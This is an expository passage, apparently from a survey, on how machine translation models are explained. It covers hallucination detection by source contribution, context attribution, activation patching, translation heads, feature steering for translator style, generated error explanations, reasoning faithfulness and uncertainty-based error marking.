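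The table gives two measures as percentages. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen translation that is not a hallucination, so guessing would score 50. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations, at the threshold that catches 90% of all hallucinations.

| Detector | Precision, fully detached | Precision, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached | AUC, all hallucinations |
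|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 70.3 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 91.7 |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 67.4 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 84.9 |
| XNLI | 60.4 | 24.1 | 98.7 | 90.9 |
| Log-probability | 31.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| COMET-QE | 6.0 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 70.2 |

For fully detached hallucinations, the source share was more than twice as precise as the log-probability and nearly matched LaBSE, without using any outside model. It was weak at detecting hallucinations in general. To catch 90% of the 323 hallucinations, a user would have to flag about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations. This gives a precision of 12.5%, a small improvement on the 9.5% from flagging every translation.

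Dale and colleagues think averaging may be the reason. Suppose nine tokens of a translation have a source share of 0.6 and three invented tokens have 0.2. The average is 0.5, which may be normal for a sound translation.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, built a hallucination detector from the relative contributions of tokens. On English–Chinese and German–English data, it did better than classifiers based on quality estimation or large pretrained models.

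The source share can also help replace a bad translation. Dale and colleagues generated ten alternatives by randomly switching off parts of the network, and chose the one with the highest source share. Annotators judged the results for 200 sentences, more than half of which had originally produced hallucinations. The proportion of correct translations rose from 20% to 49%, compared with 54% when COMET-QE was used to choose and 56% with LaBSE. All three methods reduced hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

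A very low source share is good evidence that the model mostly continued its own text. It does not show why, such as a rare word or a fault in the training data, and the average does not show which words lack support. A high share does not mean that the model used the source correctly. Dale and colleagues found that less severe errors had similar source shares to correct translations. If a model writes "El doctor" for the doctor's sentence because it makes all doctors masculine, it may still take most of its information from the source.

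### Tracing words to earlier sentences

A translation can also depend on text outside the sentence. If the sentence is "The doctor finished the shift", only an earlier sentence can show that the doctor is a woman. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduces PECoRe, a method that finds the target words affected by context and then looks for the cue that influenced each one.

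In their example, a model that receives the preceding text translates a question into French as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" ("Are they at the hotel?"), with the feminine pronoun "elles". Without the context it would write "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", with the masculine "ils". The analysis then proceeds as follows:

1. Keep "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" as the translation and run the model again without the context, forcing it to follow the same words. This matters because the two natural translations have different word orders and would not line up.
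2. Compare the two probability distributions at each word. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

   D = Σ_w P_with(w) · ln(P_with(w) / P_without(w))

Suppose that after "Sont-" the model gives "elles" a probability of 0.8 and "ils" 0.2 with the context, but 0.1 and 0.9 without it. Then D = 0.8 · ln 8 + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36. For "hôtel", D might be close to zero.
3. Select the words with unusually high values, here "elles".
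4. Use an attribution method to explain the difference between the two distributions at that word. The context words with the highest scores are the cues.

The first three steps can find words that nobody thought to examine. The fourth step uses the idea of contrastive attribution, but compares a model with context to the same model without it.

Sarti and colleagues tested the method on English-to-French models, using 650 examples in which people had marked the context-dependent words and the cues. They first checked how often the models got the ambiguous words right. On a set of film and television subtitles, the best model chose the correct pronoun in 83% of cases. It needed the context to do so in only 58% of cases, and in the other 25% it was also correct without the context. Those 25% matched the model's biases, such as a preference for masculine pronouns. Counting only correct pronouns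 would therefore have overestimated how well the model used context.

One of the measures Sarti and colleagues tested for step 2 was the share of total gradient importance that fell on the context. This share was poor at identifying context-dependent words, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence was among the best measures. A word can have a small share of its importance on the context and still change when the context is missing, so the overall share is unsuitable for deciding whether a particular word depends on the context.

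They then applied PECoRe to Wikipedia sentences without annotations. In one passage, "a mob of market women" forces a king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and the next sentence begins "In a carriage, they traveled back to Paris". The model correctly wrote "ils sont retournés" without the first sentence, but switched to the feminine "elles sont retournées" when the first sentence was included. PECoRe traced "elles" to the market women, although "they" refers to the king and Madam Elizabeth, and French uses the masculine for a mixed group. In another passage, a rugby score of 26-00 became "26:00", apparently because the previous sentence gave a time as 10:00.

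These are selected examples, so they do not show how often such errors happen. PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance) is also evaluated for plausibility, because human annotations are treated as the correct answers. The comparison with and without context is direct evidence that the context changed the word. The link to a particular cue is less certain, since it depends on the attribution method. An analyst could check it by replacing "market women" with "market traders" and seeing whether "elles" becomes "ils".

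### Large language models

When a large language model translates, its prompt adds further contexts to measure. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) applied ALTI, which ALTI+ extends, to Llama-2 and Tower, a version of Llama-2 trained further for translation. Each prompt contained five example translations before the new source sentence.

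In the models without training on translated text, the first example contributed more than any other in over 95% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if order made no difference. Position in the prompt does not fully explain this, because an instruction placed before the examples contributed little. Training on translated text reduced the influence of the examples. In one failure, Tower copied the translation from the first example word for word, and the actual source sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as that example.

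This case suggests that a low source contribution can still reveal a hallucination, but Dale and colleagues' thresholds do not apply here because the examples, source sentence and prefix now share the total. The source's share can fall simply because the prompt is longer, so an analyst would have to compare translations made with the same kind of prompt. Computing the scores also takes so much memory that Zaranis and colleagues had to leave out long prompts, even though their models had only 7 billion parameters.

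Language models also hallucinate differently. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes fluent additions of only a few words in commercial translations. One English sentence mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation attributed the programme to North Korea, which the sentence did not name. The source may well have prompted this addition, because its subject suggests North Korea. If so, the added words could have a high source share even though the source does not support them. LaBSE, the best detector in Dale and colleagues' comparison, was also inadequate for detecting small additions in Vasileva and Sim's first experiments.

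One method checks translations without access to attention weights, so it uses a separate program to align the words of the two texts. It flags runs of at least two or three target words that have no counterpart in the source. This shows the user where to look, but it misses single added words and gives no evidence of how the model produced any of the added words.

Recent work has applied relevance measures to language models in other tasks. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses a version of LRP with rules for Transformers in models that process more than text. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) reports that when systems answer questions from supplied documents, hallucinated passages draw more on the model's own earlier output, while sound passages draw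 more on the documents. This resembles overreliance on the target prefix, but an answer can use only part of a document, whereas a translation has to cover the whole source.

Another way to measure reliance on the source is to block the model's attention to it and measure how much worse the model predicts a fixed translation. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) does this by blocking attention to the corresponding source sentences in the middle eight layers. It then subtracts the effect of doing the same with an unrelated source, because blocking attention can worsen prediction whatever the source contains. For example, if blocking raises the average loss per token by 0.50 with the real source and by 0.10 with an unrelated one, the difference of 0.40 is a better estimate of how much the model used the matching content.

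A customer of a commercial service that returns only text can still roughly reproduce PECoRe's first comparison by translating a sentence with and without the one before it. If "ils" becomes "elles", the earlier sentence affected the pronoun. To find out which word caused the change, she would have to alter the earlier sentence one word at a time.

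## Explaining a translation by the model components behind it

A word score can show that "her" mattered to "La", but not how the model used it. The model may have represented the doctor as a woman, or it may only have learned that "La" is common in translations of sentences with "her". To find out, researchers look inside an open model for the part that does a particular job. The part may be an attention head, a neuron (a single number in an activation vector) or a learned feature (a pattern across many neurons that a second network picks out).

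Analysts usually find a candidate component, change its output and measure how the translation changes. In ablation, they remove the component's contribution, often by setting it to zero. In activation patching, they replace the component's activation with one from another run of the same model. Setting the contribution to zero may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Patching reduces that risk because the replacement activation comes from a real run.

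### Swapping "her" for "his"

"The doctor finished his shift" is a good partner for the sentence with "her". The two have the same number of words, and their translations differ only in gender because "su" means both "his" and "her". Suppose the model gives "La" a probability of 0.10 and "El" 0.85 for the sentence with "his" (invented numbers again). The log-ratio of "La" to "El" is then −2.14, which is 3.17 lower than the 1.03 for the sentence with "her".

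1. Run the model on the sentence with "her" and save the activations.
2. Run it on the sentence with "his" and record the log-ratio of −2.14.
3. Run it on the sentence with "his" again, but replace the output of one attention head with the saved output from the first run. The rest of the network continues from there as usual.
4. Record the new log-ratio. If it is −0.50, the replacement has restored 1.64 of the 3.17, or 52%.

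This result would suggest that the head carries the doctor's gender, but the analyst should rule out other explanations. Putting the head's activation from the "his" run into the "her" run should favour "El". The two articles should keep about the same total probability, as they did when the analyst deleted "her". An activation from "A doctor finished his shift" should have little effect on the log-ratio. The head should also matter when the sentence is about an engineer or a teacher.

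Patching can also show how the gender information reaches the decoder, which the cross-attention weights could not. If replacing only the encoder state at "doctor" is enough to produce "La", the encoder has already added the gender information to that state. If the analyst has to replace the state at "her", the decoder gets the gender information from that state.

The analyst's findings depend on which pair of sentences they compare. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses some pairs that differ only in a name, such as "Ronald" and "Amy", which isolates the gender of the name. Other pairs bring in a stereotype by replacing a stereotyped occupation with an explicitly male noun, such as "photographer" with "man". An analyst who suspects that the model relies on "shift" has to change that word as well as the pronoun.

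### Finding candidates

A model with the layout of Marian-MT has 144 attention heads, including those in the encoder, so an analyst could test them all on one sentence. When the model is larger or the components are smaller, there are more components to test, and it is worth narrowing the search first.

Attention weights can suggest which components to examine. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) gave three English-to-Italian models pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun, such as "he" and "she" for the same librarian. A pair counted as correct only if the model got the person's gender right in both sentences. OPUS-MT got 6% of pairs right, NLLB-200 30% and mBART 38%. In the correct pairs, the researchers looked for encoder heads with an unusually large attention weight between the occupation and the pronoun. They found one in OPUS-MT,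 in the second layer, and at least two in each of the other models, in deeper layers.

Manna and colleagues say that these weights do not establish a causal link to the translation, and they propose activation patching as a next step. The low scores would limit what patching could find. None of the models wrote the feminine form for a mechanic who was "she", and if the pronoun hardly changes the probabilities, patching any head would have little difference to restore. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) applies a similar analysis to models without an encoder. It includes the step where the model writes the article, because that is where Italian first shows the gender, but it also measures only attention.

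Probes can also find candidates. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as gender, from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *It's How You Ask* (2026) therefore combines probes with patching in a 28-layer language model, using 1,034 pairs of prompts that differ in gender-associated wording. Both methods pointed to the early layers. The two methods can disagree, because the state at "finished" could reveal the doctor's gender without affecting the article.

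### Neurons in earlier translation models

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, studied single neurons in LSTM models. They reasoned that separately trained models would develop similar neurons for important jobs, so they ranked each neuron by how closely it correlated with neurons in other models. Setting the top 50 of 500 neurons to zero in an English-to-Spanish model lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3.

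Some neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence, its tense or whether it was inside brackets. Bau and colleagues then tried to control the translation by setting neurons to values typical of another tense, number or gender. Changing one neuron turned the past tense into the present in 67% of cases. With five neurons, they changed the number in 37% of cases and the gender in 21%, and changing more neurons did not help. They suspect that number and gender are spread more widely across the network.

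One of their examples shows how a successful intervention can be misleading. The model normally translated "The interested parties" as the feminine "Las partes interesadas". After the intervention, it produced the masculine "Los partidos interados". But "partidos" usually means political parties and "interados" is not a Spanish word, so the neuron had affected more than gender.

Later work has continued the search in language models. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) identifies masculine, feminine and gender-neutral neurons and switches off those for the unwanted genders. *Beyond Components* (2025) divides the computation inside attention heads into separate directions. Replacing the values along gender-related directions with their averages from the opposite gender, and amplifying them, reliably reversed the model's preference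 between "he" and "she". A whole head may therefore be too large a unit for explaining how a model handles gender.

### Translation heads

Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads that make a language model translate. They divided translation into two tasks, choosing the target language and preserving the meaning, and designed a damaged prompt for each. The intact prompt contained five example translations and no instruction.

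- To hide the target language, they replaced the example translations with correct translations into various other languages.
- To hide the need to preserve meaning, they replaced the example translations with unrelated sentences in the right language.

They then gave each head a score for each kind of damage:

Δ = log P(correct token | damaged prompt, head replaced) − log P(correct token | damaged prompt)

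The replacement was the head's average activation over many intact prompts. If this replacement raised the probability of the correct token from 0.10 to 0.30, for example, Δ would be ln 3, or about 1.10. A translation has many tokens, so the researchers measured Δ at the position where predictions from the intact and damaged prompts differed most, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The experiments covered models from the Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 families and 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back. Only five to ten heads, fewer than 1% of the total, had markedly higher scores than the rest, and they were largely the same in every direction. The two jobs used mostly different heads. In Gemma-3-12B, only 13% of the heads in the top 5% for either job were in the top 5% for both. The evidence is most complete for this model, the only one with separate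 results for all 20 directions. The smallest models had more high-scoring heads, and replacing some of their other heads made the correct token less likely.

#### Adding and removing 1% of the heads

To test whether the top heads were enough to produce a translation, Lasnier and colleagues gave the model a source sentence with no examples and no instruction to translate. As it generated text, they added the average outputs of the top 1% of heads for each job, a technique called steering. Gemma-3-12B then reached an average BLEU score of 34.9 for translations from English, compared with 37.5 for ordinary prompts with five examples. The steered model also matched or beat the same model given an explicit instruction. Steering the heads for only one job worked much worse.

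Lasnier and colleagues also did the reverse. They gave the model an instruction and set the top heads to zero. In translation from English, removing 1% of the language heads caused a collapse. One French translation switched to Spanish for "dióxido de carbono" and finished in English. Removing the translation heads lowered quality more gradually, and the model translated poorly and repeated the source. In translation into English, removing the translation heads caused severe damage, while removing the language heads lowered quality more gradually and left the output in English. They think the model defaults to English because English dominates the training data. Removing random heads did not have these effects, so the damage did not come just from having fewer heads.

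A single example in the prompt was enough to find nearly the same heads, and so was measuring at the first token of the translation. The strength of the steering mattered more. Results were best when the added outputs were multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 3, and negative factors were very disruptive.

### Evidence for language-neutral representations

The outputs of the translation heads also worked across languages. Lasnier and colleagues steered the language heads with outputs from one language pair, such as English to French, and the translation heads with outputs from another. The model still translated into the language set by the language heads, with about the same quality. Wolof was an exception, probably because the model is weak in that language. The top translation head's average outputs were also similar across language pairs, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.7 and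 0.9 (1 means the vectors point the same way). The top language head's average outputs were similar mainly when the target language was the same.

This is good evidence for a language-neutral signal to preserve the source's meaning, but it is not evidence that the model represents the meaning of "The doctor finished her shift" the same way in English and Spanish, because an average over many prompts cannot contain the content of one sentence. On that question, Lasnier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models often processed other languages through English-centred representations.

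The researchers also converted each head's output into the vocabulary entries it most resembled. For Swahili, the language head in one model gave "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The translation heads gave words in many languages and scripts, which the researchers take as further support for language neutrality. This evidence is weaker, because such a mixture could also be noise. In Gemma-3-12B, the list for English to French included "Vegetation", "Cryptocurrency" and "Tooth".

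### Learned features for a translator's style

Neurons are awkward units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. As *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) explains, language models store concepts in superposition, meaning that the concepts overlap in the same activations, and this makes a single attribute such as style hard to isolate. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts an activation vector z into a much longer list of features h, and then uses h to reconstruct z:

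h = ReLU((z − b₁)W₁ + b₂)
z* = hW₂ + b₁

The autoencoder learns the matrices W and the vectors b, z* is the reconstruction of z, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct z accurately while keeping most features at zero. It might, for instance, turn 2,000 activations into 16,000 features, of which only 50 are active for a given token. Researchers hope that each active feature stands for one recognisable thing.

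Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, used such features to make models imitate particular literary translators. They worked with novels in seven languages, and each novel had two professional English translations.

1. They prompted the model with 20 passages by the chosen translator, and separately with machine translations or passages by the other translator.
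2. They ran the activations from one layer through an existing autoencoder and selected 40 features that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt.
3. As the model translated a new passage, they raised the features typical of the chosen translator and lowered the others.

A classifier trained to recognise the translators scored the results. The table shows the average probability it gave to the intended translator. The ranges cover two ways of choosing the contrasting passages.

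| Model | No examples | 20 examples in the prompt | Steered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.31–0.33 |

Translation quality, as measured by the automatic metric COMET, did not fall. Two steering methods without an autoencoder did better on Llama, with 0.36 and 0.38, though only one layer of that model had an autoencoder available. The classifier was also less reliable when Scalena and colleagues made the steering extremely strong. For some languages, it rated the text as almost certainly written by a human, although the output was often incoherent.

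They then asked whether steering affects the model the same way as examples in the prompt. On Gemma 2 2B, a probe trained only on prompts with examples detected the human style in 94% of cases where steering had changed the classifier's verdict and 7% of cases where it had not. This suggests that the two methods affect the layer similarly, but many different computations could produce the same activations.

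The experiment shows that the selected features influence style. Sarti calls them interpretable, but Scalena and colleagues leave to future work what each feature stands for and how the features combine to produce a style. If a translator asked why the model chose a certain phrase, the best available answer would be a list of numbered features.

### Explaining one particular output

Translation heads can help explain why "La doctora terminó su turno" is in Spanish and has the same meaning as the source. They do not explain why it begins with "La" rather than "El", because both are Spanish translations of "The". To explain that, the analyst needs the "her" and "his" runs, using activations from those two sentences instead of averages.

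Even the general findings do not hold for every sentence. Lasnier and colleagues give five examples of steering from English to French. Steering only the translation heads produced Chinese or Spanish in three of them, as expected, but French in the other two. Steering only the language heads produced "Vrai" ("True") in two examples but full French translations in the other three. In another set of examples, removing 1% of the translation heads did not harm the translation of a sentence about carbon dioxide emissions. To explain a particular translation by these heads, an analyst therefore has to repeat the intervention on that translation.

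*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) attempts a much fuller account of one output, although that output is not a translation. A language model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The paper divides the model's parameters into small subcomponents and selects 150 that mattered for this word. With only those 150 switched on, the probability of "her" rose to 1.000.

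That result means the selection had lost whatever made the full model uncertain. In the doctor's sentence, a similar account that raised the probability of "La" from 0.70 to 1.00 would show why "La" was ahead but leave out the reasons for "El". In a harder test, the researchers switched off whichever combination of the other subcomponents did the most harm, and the probability fell to 0.443. They conclude that the 150 selected subcomponents do not capture all of the relevant computation.

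### When several components do the same job

Ablation has the same weakness as deleting words, because another component may compensate for the one removed. Suppose two heads carry information about the doctor's gender. Removing the first lowers the log-ratio from 1.03 to 0.95, and removing the second lowers it to 0.98, so neither seems to matter. Removing both lowers it to −1.10, and the model writes "El".

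This concern is realistic because the two largest contributions to "her" in the princess example came through different pathways. An analyst can remove heads in groups, as Lasnier and colleagues did, and can also restore them. If either head alone is enough to produce "La", patching it into the "his" run should reveal its effect even though removing it from the "her" run did not. But the analyst cannot test every combination, since the 144 heads in the Marian-MT layout form 10,296 pairs, and larger groups add many more.

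If two redundant heads can each restore 80% of the difference on their own, the explanation should name both and say that either is sufficient. It would be wrong to attribute 80% of the choice to one head and the remaining 20% to the other.

### When labels are too neat

A name such as "gender neuron" can refer to neurons with different functions. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) uses it for neurons that respond to stereotyped words like "nurse" and "guard" and change the probabilities of "woman" and "man". In the doctor's sentence, such a neuron might respond to "shift". If it did, an explanation that credits a "gender neuron" would sound right but omit that the model had used a stereotype instead of the pronoun.

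A head's label also depends on the test used to assign it. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* tested single-word translation and described heads by where their attention went. Besides heads that focus on the source, it found "indicator heads" that focus on cues such as a language name or a colon, and "positional heads" that spread their attention evenly. When Lasnier and colleagues applied their own tests to the same model, they classified four of its five most important heads as language heads, but the most important one scored close to zero. The two studies damaged the prompt in different ways, so both may be right about what they measured.

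The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems with features learned by sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders can duplicate a feature, split one concept across several features, or find different features when training starts from different random numbers. If a second autoencoder for the same model has no feature for "female person", the first one's feature may reflect the autoencoder more than the translation model.

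Researchers can answer these objections by treating a label as a prediction. A head that carries the doctor's gender should change the article when "her" becomes "his", but not when "shift" becomes "meeting" or when the doctor becomes plural. If the head fails one of these tests, researchers can still report that restoring its output recovered 52% of the difference between "La" and "El" in this sentence.

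## Explanations in words and marked errors

Language models write explanations in ordinary sentences, and other programs mark the words of a translation that are probably wrong. Nearly everyone can read these explanations, while few translators can use a list of attention heads. Because the explanations are so easy to understand, people can easily mistake what they are about.

Suppose a model translates "The doctor finished her shift" as "El doctor terminó su turno". The translation is wrong because "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. This explanation would be just as true if a person had written the translation. A claim that the model uses the masculine for nearly all doctors would explain why it wrote "El", but that claim needs evidence about the model.

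### xTower

Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2024) trained xTower, a language model with 13 billion parameters, to explain errors in translations. The model receives the source sentence, the translation with its error spans already marked as minor or major, and a quality label from "weak" to "best". The marks can come from human annotators or from xCOMET, a model trained to evaluate translations. xTower then writes an explanation for each error span, followed by a corrected translation.

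In one example, a German translation of "All were wearing avalanche beacons" renders "avalanche beacons" as "Lawinenschilder", which is marked as a major error. The explanation is that this word means "avalanche signs", whereas beacons are devices for locating people under the snow. The corrected translation uses "Lawinensuchgeräte".

Treviso and colleagues trained xTower on explanations and corrections written by GPT-4. GPT-4 received 33,442 translations in which people had marked 63,188 errors, and in half of the cases it also received a human reference translation. It had no information about the networks that had produced the errors, so neither model had any basis for explaining how those networks chose their words.

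Annotators rated how closely each explanation related to the marked error, how well it helped them understand the error, and how well it guided them towards a better translation. Treviso and colleagues call the scales six-point, although the slider for relatedness ran from 0 (unrelated) to 6 (fully related).

| Average rating | Source of the marks | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
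| Relatedness to the error | xCOMET | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Relatedness to the error | People | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Understanding the error | People | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Guidance towards a better translation | People | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The ratings for understanding and guidance are probably higher than a user would give. They cover only 182 explanations, all for errors that people had marked, and Treviso and colleagues had removed explanations with a relatedness below 4. A user without a human annotator would have to rely on a program such as xCOMET, which marked 108,507 spans in the test data, compared with the 69,564 that people marked.

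Marking correct words as an error can result in an explanation of a fault that doesn't exist. When "Balenciaga-Chef" (the German for "Balenciaga boss") was marked by mistake, xTower's explanation was that the hyphen was not incorrect but could seem awkward. In other cases, its explanations correctly described the marked words as fine. Treviso and colleagues counted 28% of the explanations as useful despite a wrong mark, 27% as worthless because of a wrong mark, and another 14% as failing to explain a real error.

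xTower's corrections raised the average COMET score of the English-to-German translations from 78.4 to 81.3. This is weak evidence for the value of the explanations, because xTower scored 82.2 when it translated the English from scratch, without any marks or explanations.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A chatbot user can also ask the model why it wrote "La". The model generates its answer the same way it translates, one token at a time, with the translation and the question now in its prompt. Self-attention lets it use vectors computed for the earlier text, but the procedure doesn't require the answer to describe how those vectors led to "La", and a good explanation of the grammar would be just as probable.

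Suppose the answer is: "I chose 'La' because 'her' refers back to the doctor, so the article and the noun both have to be feminine." This is fluent and plausible, and everything in it about English and Spanish is correct. But if the model relied on "shift" instead, the answer is false as an explanation of why the model chose "La".

An analyst can test the model's explanation by replacing "her" with "his" in a new conversation, where the earlier translation can't influence the result. If the pronoun made the article feminine, "La" should become "El". If the probability of "La" only falls from 0.70 to 0.66, the pronoun was not the reason. If replacing "shift" with "meeting" then lowers the probability to 0.20, "shift" is a better explanation. Asking the model whether it is sure can't replace this test, because it would only produce more text of the same kind.

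Passing this test does not prove every detail of an answer. If "his" does produce "El", the pronoun matters, but the model may not have gone through the steps it described.

### Reasoning text before the translation

Many language models can write out reasoning before they answer. For the sentence about the doctor, a model might write "The pronoun is 'her', so the doctor is a woman." Unlike an answer to a later question, this reasoning comes before the translation, so the model can use it when choosing each word. But the model might have chosen the same words without it.

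Reasoning text has done little to improve translation quality in general-purpose models. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026) had four models from 2025 translate English into nine languages with and without reasoning text. All four had better average scores without it, by 0.3 points for Claude 4 Opus and 3.8 for DeepSeek-R1. The open models mostly translated one segment after another and seldom considered alternatives. In *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025) found that reasoning made little difference in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Newer models may behave differently.

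The reasoning text could affect translations even when average quality is similar, by improving some and damaging others. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) inserted the word "wait" when a model was about to stop reasoning, to make it continue, and 55 of 64 quality scores fell. Longer reasoning helped most of the models revise a draft but hardly helped them translate directly. These results show that the text can change a translation, but not whether the reasons in it cause the change.

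Zebaze and colleagues trained a small model to translate English into Xhosa, and in some versions it first learned to write an explanation of how to get from the source to the translation. None of the six kinds of explanation they tested improved on ordinary training on sentence pairs. Training on text from multi-step translation methods improved on it by up to 3.5 BLEU points, mainly because that text included trial translations with wording the model could reuse.

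#### Changing a step in the reasoning

*Measuring AI Reasoning* proposes a more direct test.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that if a model depends on a step in its reasoning, changing that step should predictably change the answer. If the answer stays the same, the written reasoning is weak evidence about how the model reached it.

In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) applied this kind of test to two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B. The models translated 100 English sentences into each of seven languages. GPT-5.2 then checked every sentence of the reasoning for errors, and Bao and Carpuat kept those it flagged in at least three of five attempts. In one case, Qwen3-8B translated a chick's "down" in its reasoning as "plumilla", Spanish for a pen nib, and the same word appeared in the translation.

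Bao and Carpuat edited the flagged steps, put the edited reasoning back into the prompt, and had the model translate again. Deleting a flagged step from Qwen3-8B's reasoning resolved at most 7% of the errors in any language. For Ministral-3-8B, it resolved 41–61% in six languages and 5% in Cantonese. They conclude that reasoning for translation has limited faithfulness, which fits the Qwen3-8B results much better than the Ministral-3-8B results.

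For Ministral-3-8B in Spanish, deleting the step resolved 61% of the errors, but merely adding a warning that the step might be wrong resolved 55%. Some of the effect may therefore come from rerunning the translation with the reasoning in the prompt, where the model may treat it differently from reasoning it has just generated.

Some of the flagged steps were not errors. Bilingual annotators checked a sample of Qwen3-8B's flagged steps and confirmed errors in 93% of them for Urdu, but only half for Spanish. They judged that 84% of the confirmed Spanish errors also appeared in the translation. This does not show that the reasoning caused the translation errors, since the model could have misread the source in the same way twice.

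For the doctor's sentence, an analyst could change the reasoning to "The doctor is a man" and leave "her" in the source. If the model still writes "La", the translation did not depend on the reasoning, but the original reason may have been right, because the model can use "her" directly. Changing the reasoning tests whether the text affects the translation, but the analyst has to change the source to test whether the stated reason is true.

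#### Reasoning that lists phrase pairs

Reasoning text can also take a more limited form that is easier to check. Bouthors, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation*, gave a model up to three similar sentences with their translations. They trained it to list matching phrases, such as "raised funds" and "a levé des fonds" for English to French, before translating. These pairs resemble those used in statistical translation, except that the model may adapt a phrase or invent a new one.

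The model did better than one trained without the lists in 14 of 16 combinations of language and subject area. Adding a full draft after the list lowered quality in subject areas the model had trained on, but raised it in an unfamiliar one. A translator can check whether a listed pair comes from an earlier translation and whether the new translation uses it, but the list doesn't show whether the model would have chosen the same phrase without it.

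### Errors marked by a trained evaluator

An error span is a much shorter explanation. A program that highlights "El" in "El doctor terminó su turno" shows where a problem is but does not describe the problem or its cause.

xCOMET learned to mark errors from examples that people had annotated. For each token it estimates the probability of a minor, major or critical error. Suppose these are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05 for "El". The standard version only gives a yes-or-no mark, and it might leave the word unmarked because "no error" has a probability of 0.60. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, added the three error probabilities together instead, which here gives 0.40. A cautious user can then choose to check every word above 0.30.

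When Sarti and colleagues tested the standard version on English-to-Italian translations, a translator had changed 51–60% of the words it marked, but it found only 26–32% of all the changed words. A user who checked only the marked words would have missed most of the words the translator changed.

### Errors marked by the translator's own uncertainty

A translation model's uncertainty can also point to errors, without training on annotated examples. The simplest measure is surprisal, −log P(token), which is high when the model gave the token a low probability. Entropy can measure how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary, as well as the spread of attention weights.

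A more elaborate measure uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Sarti and colleagues ran the model ten times with different parts switched off and calculated the variance of the surprisal:

variance = (1/n) Σₖ (sₖ − s̄)²

Here sₖ is the surprisal in run k, s̄ is the average surprisal, and n is the number of runs. If three runs give "La" probabilities of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.72, the variance in surprisal is about 0.0005. If they give 0.95, 0.40 and 0.75, the variance is about 0.13, which suggests that the model has not learned a stable basis for the choice.

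Sarti and colleagues compared 14 measures in 12 translation directions, using output from three open models. The table shows average precision, which summarises what share of the marked words are real errors as the user marks more words. Marking words at random gives an average precision equal to the share of all words that count as errors.

| Method | mBART-50 | Aya23 | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
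| Entropy of attention weights (average) | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Entropy of output probabilities | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Variance under dropout | 0.47 | – | 0.26 |
| xCOMET-XXL, standard | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| xCOMET-XXL, added probabilities | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Variance under dropout did slightly better than the standard xCOMET, but adding xCOMET's error probabilities gave the best results throughout. Attention entropy was hardly better than chance. Aya23, the only large language model in the comparison, has no dropout layers and so no result for dropout variance. The most successful uncertainty measure is therefore untested on the kind of model that now dominates translation.

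Uncertainty is also different from error. If the source is "The doctor finished the shift", a model may divide its probability evenly between "La" and "El", although either can be correct. For the sentence with "her", a biased model may wrongly give "El" a probability of 0.98, and none of the probability-based measures would then be likely to mark the word. Uncertainty can warn readers about words that were difficult for the model, but not about its confident mistakes.

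#### When annotators disagree

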